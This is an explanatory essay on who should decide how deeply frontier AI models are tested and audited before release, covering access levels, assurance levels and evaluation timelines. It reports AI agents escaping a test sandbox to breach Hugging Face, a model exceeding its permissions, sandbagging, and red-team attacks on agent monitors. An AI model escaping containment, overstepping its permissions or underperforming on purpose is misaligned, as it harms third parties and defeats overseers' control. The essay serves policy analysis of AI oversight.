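# Who should decide how deeply a frontier AI model is verified before release

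## What depth of verification means and who decides it today

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable in existence. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, often lets outside organisations test it too, and then publishes the results in a long document called a system card. Few rules specify how thorough the testing must be. A developer may give outsiders three days or a month. It may show them only the finished product, or let them see its training records and question its staff. Depth of verification means how much of the model and the company someone examines before release, how closely they examine it, and how much they rely on the developer's word. Developers, independent evaluators and public authorities each have some claim to set it.

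An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is broader, because an outsider examines the developer's claims and practices, as well as its models, against stated criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and an auditor can check it claim by claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) build on these ideas in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a detailed scheme for auditing frontier developers. Several of these researchers work at organisations that would carry out the audits, so they may have an interest in recommending more of them.

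### What evaluators look at

Capability tests are the most familiar part of verification. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025. The cheapest method is a large set of questions, with the answers marked by another AI model against a rubric written by experts. In agent tests, the model receives tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden string of text inside a target computer system. Expert red-teamers, who try to draw dangerous help out of the model, learn more than an automated test would reveal, but they cover fewer areas and usually run each scenario only once. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.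 For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists an uplift trial on virology protocols.

Safeguards need separate tests, in which evaluators try to get past the filters, monitors and account checks that a developer puts around its model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users and security controls under separate headings. A model can refuse a harmful request the first time and comply after ten rephrasings. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic criticized current tests on roughly these grounds in November 2026, saying that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

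A third area is training and internal use. Developers use new models inside the company before selling them, so a fault can do damage before any decision about release. Reviewers look at training data and logs, the permissions that internal AI agents hold, and whether the company's monitors cover those agents. Outside evaluators have seen little of this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, notes that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces.

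Verification can also cover the company's own decisions: who approved the release, what evidence they relied on, and whether they followed the company's safety framework. The framework is the company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what results would stop a release. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of the safety culture at a frontier developer.

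None of this certifies that a model is safe. UK AISI thought the science was too young for evaluators to give confident assurance of safety. OpenAI similarly cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings. Deeper checking lowers the chance of missing a fault, and the argument over depth is about how low that chance should be and who should bear the cost of lowering it.

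### Four decisions

People who argue about verification often conflate four decisions: how deeply to examine the model, who examines it, who judges whether the findings are acceptable, and who authorises the release. Different people can make each decision. For example, a regulator could set the depth of testing and leave the release decision to the developer, or a developer could invite the best outside testers available and then overrule them.

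The release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows that an outside tester can have full control of its own judgement but too little time to reach one. Anthropic gave a first version of the model to Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, on January 24 and a second on January 26. Apollo expected the experiments it wanted to take a significant amount of time, and it declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5. (The dates and Apollo's explanation come from Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.) Whoever decides how deeply a model is tested limits what the tester can conclude, so the question of depth should be treated separately from the more familiar question of who does the testing.

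### The parts of depth

Depth of verification has at least six parts. *Scope* is what the evaluator examines, which can range from one model to every model, data centre and decision procedure in the company. *Model access* is what the evaluator can do with the model. *Information* is the non-public facts that the developer shares, and *time* is how long the evaluator has to use them. *Documentation* is the records that the developer must produce and the evaluator must leave behind. *Reliance on the developer's word* covers the statements that the evaluator accepts without checking. For example, when METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, evaluated one OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. METR could report that OpenAI had said this, but had not seen the results.

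Scope is probably the easiest of the six to get wrong. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit whose findings are correct for the part it examined but don't hold for the company as a whole. An auditor may find a flagship product well controlled while a variant for one large customer runs with fewer guardrails. Or the public interface may be secure while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are stored insecurely, so a thief could take them and run the model without safeguards.

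The parts of verification depth can be set separately. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a legislature set only the time. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then wait a set number of days, 10 at first and possibly rising to 90, before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. The rule would guarantee time for testing but would not specify what testers could see.

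### Levels of access

Access is the aspect of verification depth with the most developed vocabulary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates model access, model information and time, and grades each one.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The developer may also provide earlier versions from training, or a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse. With grey-box access, the evaluator sees the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text and some of the model's internal activity, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all of the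 internal activity, fine-tune the model towards any objective, and attack the safety filters directly.

The grades differ in what they let an evaluator find. To estimate how often a model would give a dangerous answer, a black-box tester has to ask many times and count, while a tester who can see the model's output probabilities needs fewer samples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model has but does not display, which gives a more reliable upper bound on what it can do. Some backdoors, behaviours that only a hidden trigger sets off, are very hard to detect from outputs even if the evaluator has the full training data. But an outsider can also use output probabilities to reconstruct details of the model's architecture, and a leak of test results could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think that remote interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements can probably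 contain most of these risks.

An evaluator can receive four kinds of information (training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures), each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For internal test results, the minimal level means the developer only states its findings. At the substantial level, the developer describes its methods and gives sample sizes and confidence intervals. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator reads the full reports and the red-teaming transcripts.

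Charnock and colleagues then combine the three dimensions into three access levels:

- **AL1** pairs black-box access with mostly minimal information and at least 20 business days. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses low risk.
- **AL2** adds grey-box access, deployment settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods, again with at least 20 business days. It might suit a significant jump in capability.
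- **AL3** adds white-box access, full internal reports and more than 20 business days. It might suit a step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation's outcome.

They match these levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not spell out what that means in practice, so they acknowledge that the match is an interpretation. They judge AL2 feasible for frontier companies today. When they wrote, outside evaluators had not piloted AL3's white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

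The dimensions also depend on one another. Sharing a large archive achieves little if the developer allows only a week for verification, because nobody will have time to read it. Deeper model access can partly make up for a short window, since it gives more reliable statistics from fewer runs. But extra time can't make up for limited access when a fault leaves no trace in the model's outputs.

### The AI Assurance Levels

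Access levels describe what an evaluator receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how far a sceptical outsider can rely on the conclusion. AALs also apply to audits of whole companies as well as to tests of models. The similar abbreviations are easy to confuse, and the two groups also define "black-box" access differently. Brundage and colleagues include next-word scores in the black-box access of their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. A list of what the evaluator received is more informative than either label.

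| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic safeguard failures | Capabilities that need sophisticated probing; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable; early pilots complete | $300,000 to $600,000 |
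| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training and testing logs; computing records; safety cases; interviews across several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment | $1 million or more |
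| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; material misstatements | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; tampered hardware | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

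Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs, and their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment begins soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Some other professions would not count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit.

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they mostly drop that assumption. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy parties who expect cheating, for example when verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

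An invented case makes the difference between the two lower levels concrete. A developer plans to release a model in three weeks, and the model and the company have five faults between them:

1. With the filters off, the model writes working exploit code on a plain request.
2. The developer ran its own biology test four times and reported only the lowest score.
3. The safety framework requires the head of security to sign off after reading the test results, and the signature is dated two days before the results arrived.
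4. Customers will receive a later version of the model than the one under test.
5. A research group inside the company uses a variant with no safeguards, which appears in none of the documents.

An AAL-1 team can start immediately. It runs its private test suites, finds the exploit code and reports it. It also reads an organisation chart and a summary of the safety measures, both accurate but incomplete, and talks to a few key people about reporting lines. It cannot find the other four faults this way.

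AAL-2 takes months, so the team would have to start much earlier than three weeks before release, perhaps before the model finished training. The team reruns a sample of the developer's own tests and, if the sample includes the biology test, gets a higher score than the published one. It compares the release checklist with the decision records and asks the head of security about the date. It also takes a statistical signature of the model it examined and finds that the version going to customers does not match. That makes four of the five faults. This team also misses the unlisted variant unless someone mentions it in an interview. Finding it reliably would require AAL-3, which gives the team authority over every system.

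Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration of the model's cyber safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix, but outsiders could not check that claim for themselves. The timing of tests also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught faults like those behind the breach, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in that conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer's premises and systems, but its point about timing still holds.

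### How long evaluators have had

Time is easy to compare across releases when developers or evaluators disclose it. The figures below come from miclchen's compilation, which quotes system cards and evaluators' reports. Its author says an AI model did the research, with human spot checks and corrections, so individual entries call for some caution.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
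| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (15 days according to OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; access began 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
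| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card, also put the window for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about a week. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini agree if OpenAI was counting working days. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to UK AISI, had one week with each of the two Opus models. Some earlier models may have been tested for longer. Red-teamers seem to have worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024, although miclchen infers that figure from the dates of the whole red-teaming exercise.

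The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. Only GPT-5 comes near that in the table, and only if METR's access lasted until release day, which is not publicly known. The other windows are too short even for AL1, the lowest of the three access levels. On UK AISI's own schedule, the lightest tier, which uses only automated tests, takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. The standard tier, which adds manual probing and some expert red-teaming, takes one to two weeks, and the deepest takes several weeks. By that schedule, three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 was enough for little more than the lightest tests, though UK AISI may well have become faster since it wrote the schedule.

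The sample is small and omits every release with no disclosed duration, so it cannot establish a trend. Still, nothing in it suggests that windows lengthened as models became more capable. The usable time is also shorter than the window itself. Brundage and colleagues list interface bugs that appear only after hours of running, very low query limits, and mid-evaluation model updates that invalidate earlier results.

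### Who sets the depth by default

In each of these cases the evaluator worked within terms the developer had agreed to, and developers decide whether to give evaluators access to an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluations almost always take place under confidential contracts that the two sides negotiate case by case. Those contracts settle scope, access and the right to publish. The researchers want auditors to choose their own methods and adjust the scope as problems emerge.

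The developer can also exclude a particular evaluator entirely. Anthropic reportedly declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on September 1, 2026, while granting access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

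Deeper access for assessors has not so far changed who writes the terms of an assessment. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that when OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026, it agreed different limits on scope, staff and information with different assessors. OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Without such standards, each contract determines how deep the assessment can go, and regulators and the public rarely see the contract.

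## The case for developers setting the depth

Developers want to keep most of the discretion over how deeply their models are verified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the frontier developers that belong to the Forum approach outside testing. They bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", taking account of the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. In the Forum's view, outside assessment complements a company's own safety work but does not replace it.

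### What developers know and what delay costs them

The first argument for letting developers set the depth is that their staff know how they built the model and can test it throughout training, whereas an outsider often sees it only when it is nearly finished. Staff are also the first to learn how close the model is to a dangerous capability. That matters because the Forum wants models to be checked more deeply the closer they are to danger. For a model far from any threshold, a targeted check of the developer's own results may be enough. A model near a threshold might also need an assessor who uses different methods.

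In the Forum's scheme, the developer chooses the mix of three jobs that assessors can do. They can confirm the developer's results by rerunning tests, reviewing the tests' design or following the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. They can test the same safety claims with their own methods. They can also supply skills and staff that the developer lacks, such as in classified fields.

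Outside testing also has practical limits. Fully rerunning a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, may expose trade secrets or sensitive techniques, and may depend on infrastructure that the developer cannot share securely. According to the Forum, few organisations can do this work rigorously, and the lack of technical standards makes it hard to compare assessors' results. Anyone who took over the decision from developers today would therefore be short of staff and agreed methods.

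But the Forum says that outsiders who rerun a developer's tests can find errors in how they were run, biased scoring, or results that shift when a prompt is slightly reworded. A team can know its model very well and still make mistakes in testing it. So developers' knowledge of their models is a good reason to let them plan much of the testing, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether anyone checks it.

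Delay also costs developers money, in computing as well as lost sales. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026 has a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that bears such costs has good reason to focus its testing where it will find the most problems. It also has a reason to stop early, because other people bear much of the harm if a model fails. California made this complaint when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office wrote in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not be "forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from the company's experiments.

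### Revising the rules quickly

Developers can also change their methods faster than a legislature can change a rule. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) builds on this point by comparing AI with older industries. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of an accident because they concentrate on the limited set of events that could damage the reactor core. Drug regulators look for effects they have defined in advance. AI risks are broader and vaguer. To estimate how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an assessor would need to know which steps it makes easier, for which people and for which weapons. There may be no good answers until a model that poses the danger exists.

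Karnofsky thinks that mature risk management could take decades to develop. He finds it unrealistic to hold back AI for that long, and unappealing to leave it unrestricted in the meantime. He wants companies to handle risk management the way they handle products, by releasing an early version and improving it. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company promises that if a model shows a certain capability, it will put certain protections in place. He expects early commitments to be vague and poorly justified, and suggests that critics spend less time on those flaws and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

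Anthropic is a fair test of this argument because it has published nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023, five of them in 2026. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) listed its lapses on the policy's web page. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, so they may have underestimated it. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the first policy called for.

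Anthropic then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold figure. It explained that the shorter cycle had led to rushed work and that the science could not yet support a precise margin. Those reasons are plausible, and a statute with the same faults would probably have taken longer to correct. Still, Anthropic was replacing targets it had missed. Critics who judge a framework by how often the company revises it will give credit for looser rules as well as stricter ones.

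### How OpenAI moves from a test result to a halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
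| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

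A result then passes through several hands:

1. OpenAI tests the model during development and again before release. It uses automated tests that it can repeat for each new model, with occasional deeper studies to check that the automated ones still work.
2. If the model might be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, testers look for a method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.
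3. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, further evaluation or stronger protections, as OpenAI explained when it updated the framework.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In all three areas, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

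GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to strengthen safeguards and prepare another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The framework did slow OpenAI down, but a halt at the Critical level lasts only until OpenAI has written its own standard, and OpenAI then judges whether it has met that standard.

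Competitors can also affect the outcome. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework allowed it to release a model presenting "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The previous version ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

### How Anthropic decides that a model is safe enough

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, relies more on argument than on fixed tests. It has four capability thresholds. The first covers AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage, including inside an AI company. The fourth covers AI that could automate or dramatically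 accelerate the work of large research teams.

To show whether a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic must make a case from whatever evidence it has. It stopped specifying the tests in advance in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. There is therefore no formal test for anyone to waive, and testing is deep enough when the people who approve the case find it convincing.

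Anthropic sets out the case in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. A new public model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed gets a separate analysis. Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, afterwards. If the case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

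This flexibility can lead to deeper checking. In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. With a fixed checklist, Anthropic might well have released the model without that extra work.

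The commitment to halt is much narrower. It applies only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the automated-research threshold, and only in two situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
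- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Outside these situations, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

### Who can change the depth

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final decision with executives who are also responsible for the business, whereas many other industries try to separate those roles. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisory group's request for more evaluation. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

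Anthropic has added some checks on this power. The Trust can require an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Unless the Trust requests one, an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm also reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the outcome was right.

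That makes the definition of "highly capable" important, and Anthropic can revise it. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in the scale of training, the doubled pace would equal an 81-fold increase. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed flat because other sources of progress had slowed. It said the threshold was meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and had proved hard to define. The new wording may be better, but compulsory outside review and both commitments to delay depend on this definition, so a technical revision also changed when the strictest parts of the policy apply.

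The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves developers largely free to decide how deeply their models are verified. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A signatory that gave its auditor very little access might face criticism, but nobody could use the accord to make it give more.

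Both companies address their legal duties in documents separate from their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises how the company complies with the EU Code of Practice, while the Preparedness Framework still defines its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic covers California's frontier AI law in other documents. Each company is therefore freest to change the parts of its framework that exceed legal requirements.

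### What happened in 2026

The best evidence for leaving the decision with developers is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within the scope of its permissions. Reuters relayed this account from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires safety cases, stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

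In this case, OpenAI stopped a valuable product because of its own tests, though no law required it to. But the decision came after a serious public failure in July and an investigation by California, so it is hard to know what OpenAI would have done without that pressure. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the same standard would have stopped earlier models.

In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during testing, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). This counts against the claim that developers know their models best, because Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. The incident also casts doubt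 on the idea that deeper testing is always safer, because tests of dangerous abilities can themselves cause harm if the developer fails to contain them. Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the containment.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company mainly concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. It also tests its containment by having its strongest models try to break out of the test environment.

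California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, gave a different explanation when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while misleading the public about its precautions. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state counts the attack among at least 80 cyber incidents, and no court has tested the allegations. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

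OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If that is right, the incident is weaker evidence about OpenAI's culture in particular, but it is also harder to argue that developers in general can judge how much checking their own tests need.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 raises a different problem, which is what a company will do with a bad result. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if it was far enough below the danger thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. The February rewrite removed the general pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic cited competition, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would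 set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

The reasoning is coherent, but it weakens the case for letting each developer decide how deeply to verify its models. Thorough testing protects the public only if a bad result can stop a release, and Anthropic holds that a company on its own cannot promise this unconditionally. Anthropic's policy also concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate.

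OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. It has asked for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that it has also proposed that every leading developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies do not lose out commercially. Both companies still want to do most of the testing themselves, but neither now argues that each developer should set its own minimum.

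## The case for independent evaluators setting the depth

If developers should not set their own minimum depth of verification, the people who do the checking could set it instead. Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. Their auditors would decide how to test a model, what counts as a pass and when to look further. They would then report their conclusions and recommend fixes, but would not authorise releases.

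### Who chooses what to examine

Brundage and colleagues think that a developer's commercial interests pressure its safety staff to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. An outside auditor faces much the same problem if the developer sets the scope of the audit. If the contract covers only the public version of a model, the company can truthfully announce that it passed an audit even though the auditor never saw a riskier internal version.

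This can happen without bad faith, because people tend to examine whatever is easiest to see. Some faults also appear only when parts of a system work together. A model may refuse harmful requests in an ordinary chat but still cause harm inside an agent that makes many tool calls over a long period. An auditor may discover such a problem halfway through the audit, while following up something else. If the contract rules out any change of scope, the auditor cannot investigate it further.

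Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics, ways of drawing out a behaviour and criteria for success, and to widen the scope as problems appear. The choice of metric alone can change the conclusion. For example, a developer might report that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests, while an auditor might measure how often a persistent user gets through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

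This freedom would come with restrictions. Auditors could write down their questions, metrics and pass criteria before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever measure suits them. They would also record their methods in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and where appropriate its objections would go into the final record. The company would also promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test questions without permission. Auditors could plant marked data among the questions to check later whether a model was trained on them.

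Developers may know their models better than any outsider, but outsiders find things that developers have missed. UK AISI and CAISI have both found safety problems that developers fixed before release. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises from 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers attacked the systems that monitor each company's internal AI agents. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities. How much more a developer knows than outsiders also depends on how much it shares with them, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists narrowing that gap as one of the company's aims.

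Brundage and colleagues would leave most of this work to private auditors, under public supervision. They doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists or adapt quickly enough to new kinds of model. They also don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI oversight.

### When a developer refuses access

The freedom to widen an audit does little good if the developer can refuse to cooperate. Brundage and colleagues address this with adverse inference, in which the auditor counts an unjustified refusal against the company. They cite two precedents from financial auditing: the international standard ISA 705, and AS 3105, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States.

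A financial auditor who has enough evidence and finds the accounts fair gives a clean opinion. Sometimes the auditor can't get evidence about one part of the accounts, such as the stock in a single warehouse. If the gap could matter but is confined to that part, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which means the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the missing evidence. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, for example because the company has withheld most of its bank records, the auditor issues a disclaimer and gives no opinion.

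The same approach could work for a frontier developer. If the company opened its public model to testing but withheld the logs of its internal agents, the auditor could endorse the safety case except for its claims about internal use. If the company withheld most of the evidence behind the safety case, the auditor would issue a disclaimer. Apollo Research did something similar when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, although the reason was a lack of time rather than access.

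A disclaimer is weaker than an adverse inference in the usual legal sense, because an auditor who disclaims only admits ignorance, whereas a court that draws an adverse inference assumes the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "adverse inference" but cite the practice of disclaiming. A disclaimer seems easier to defend, because a developer can have good reasons to withhold information. Privacy law restricts access to some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. To allow for such cases, the proposal applies only to refusals without adequate justification and sends disputes to arbitration.

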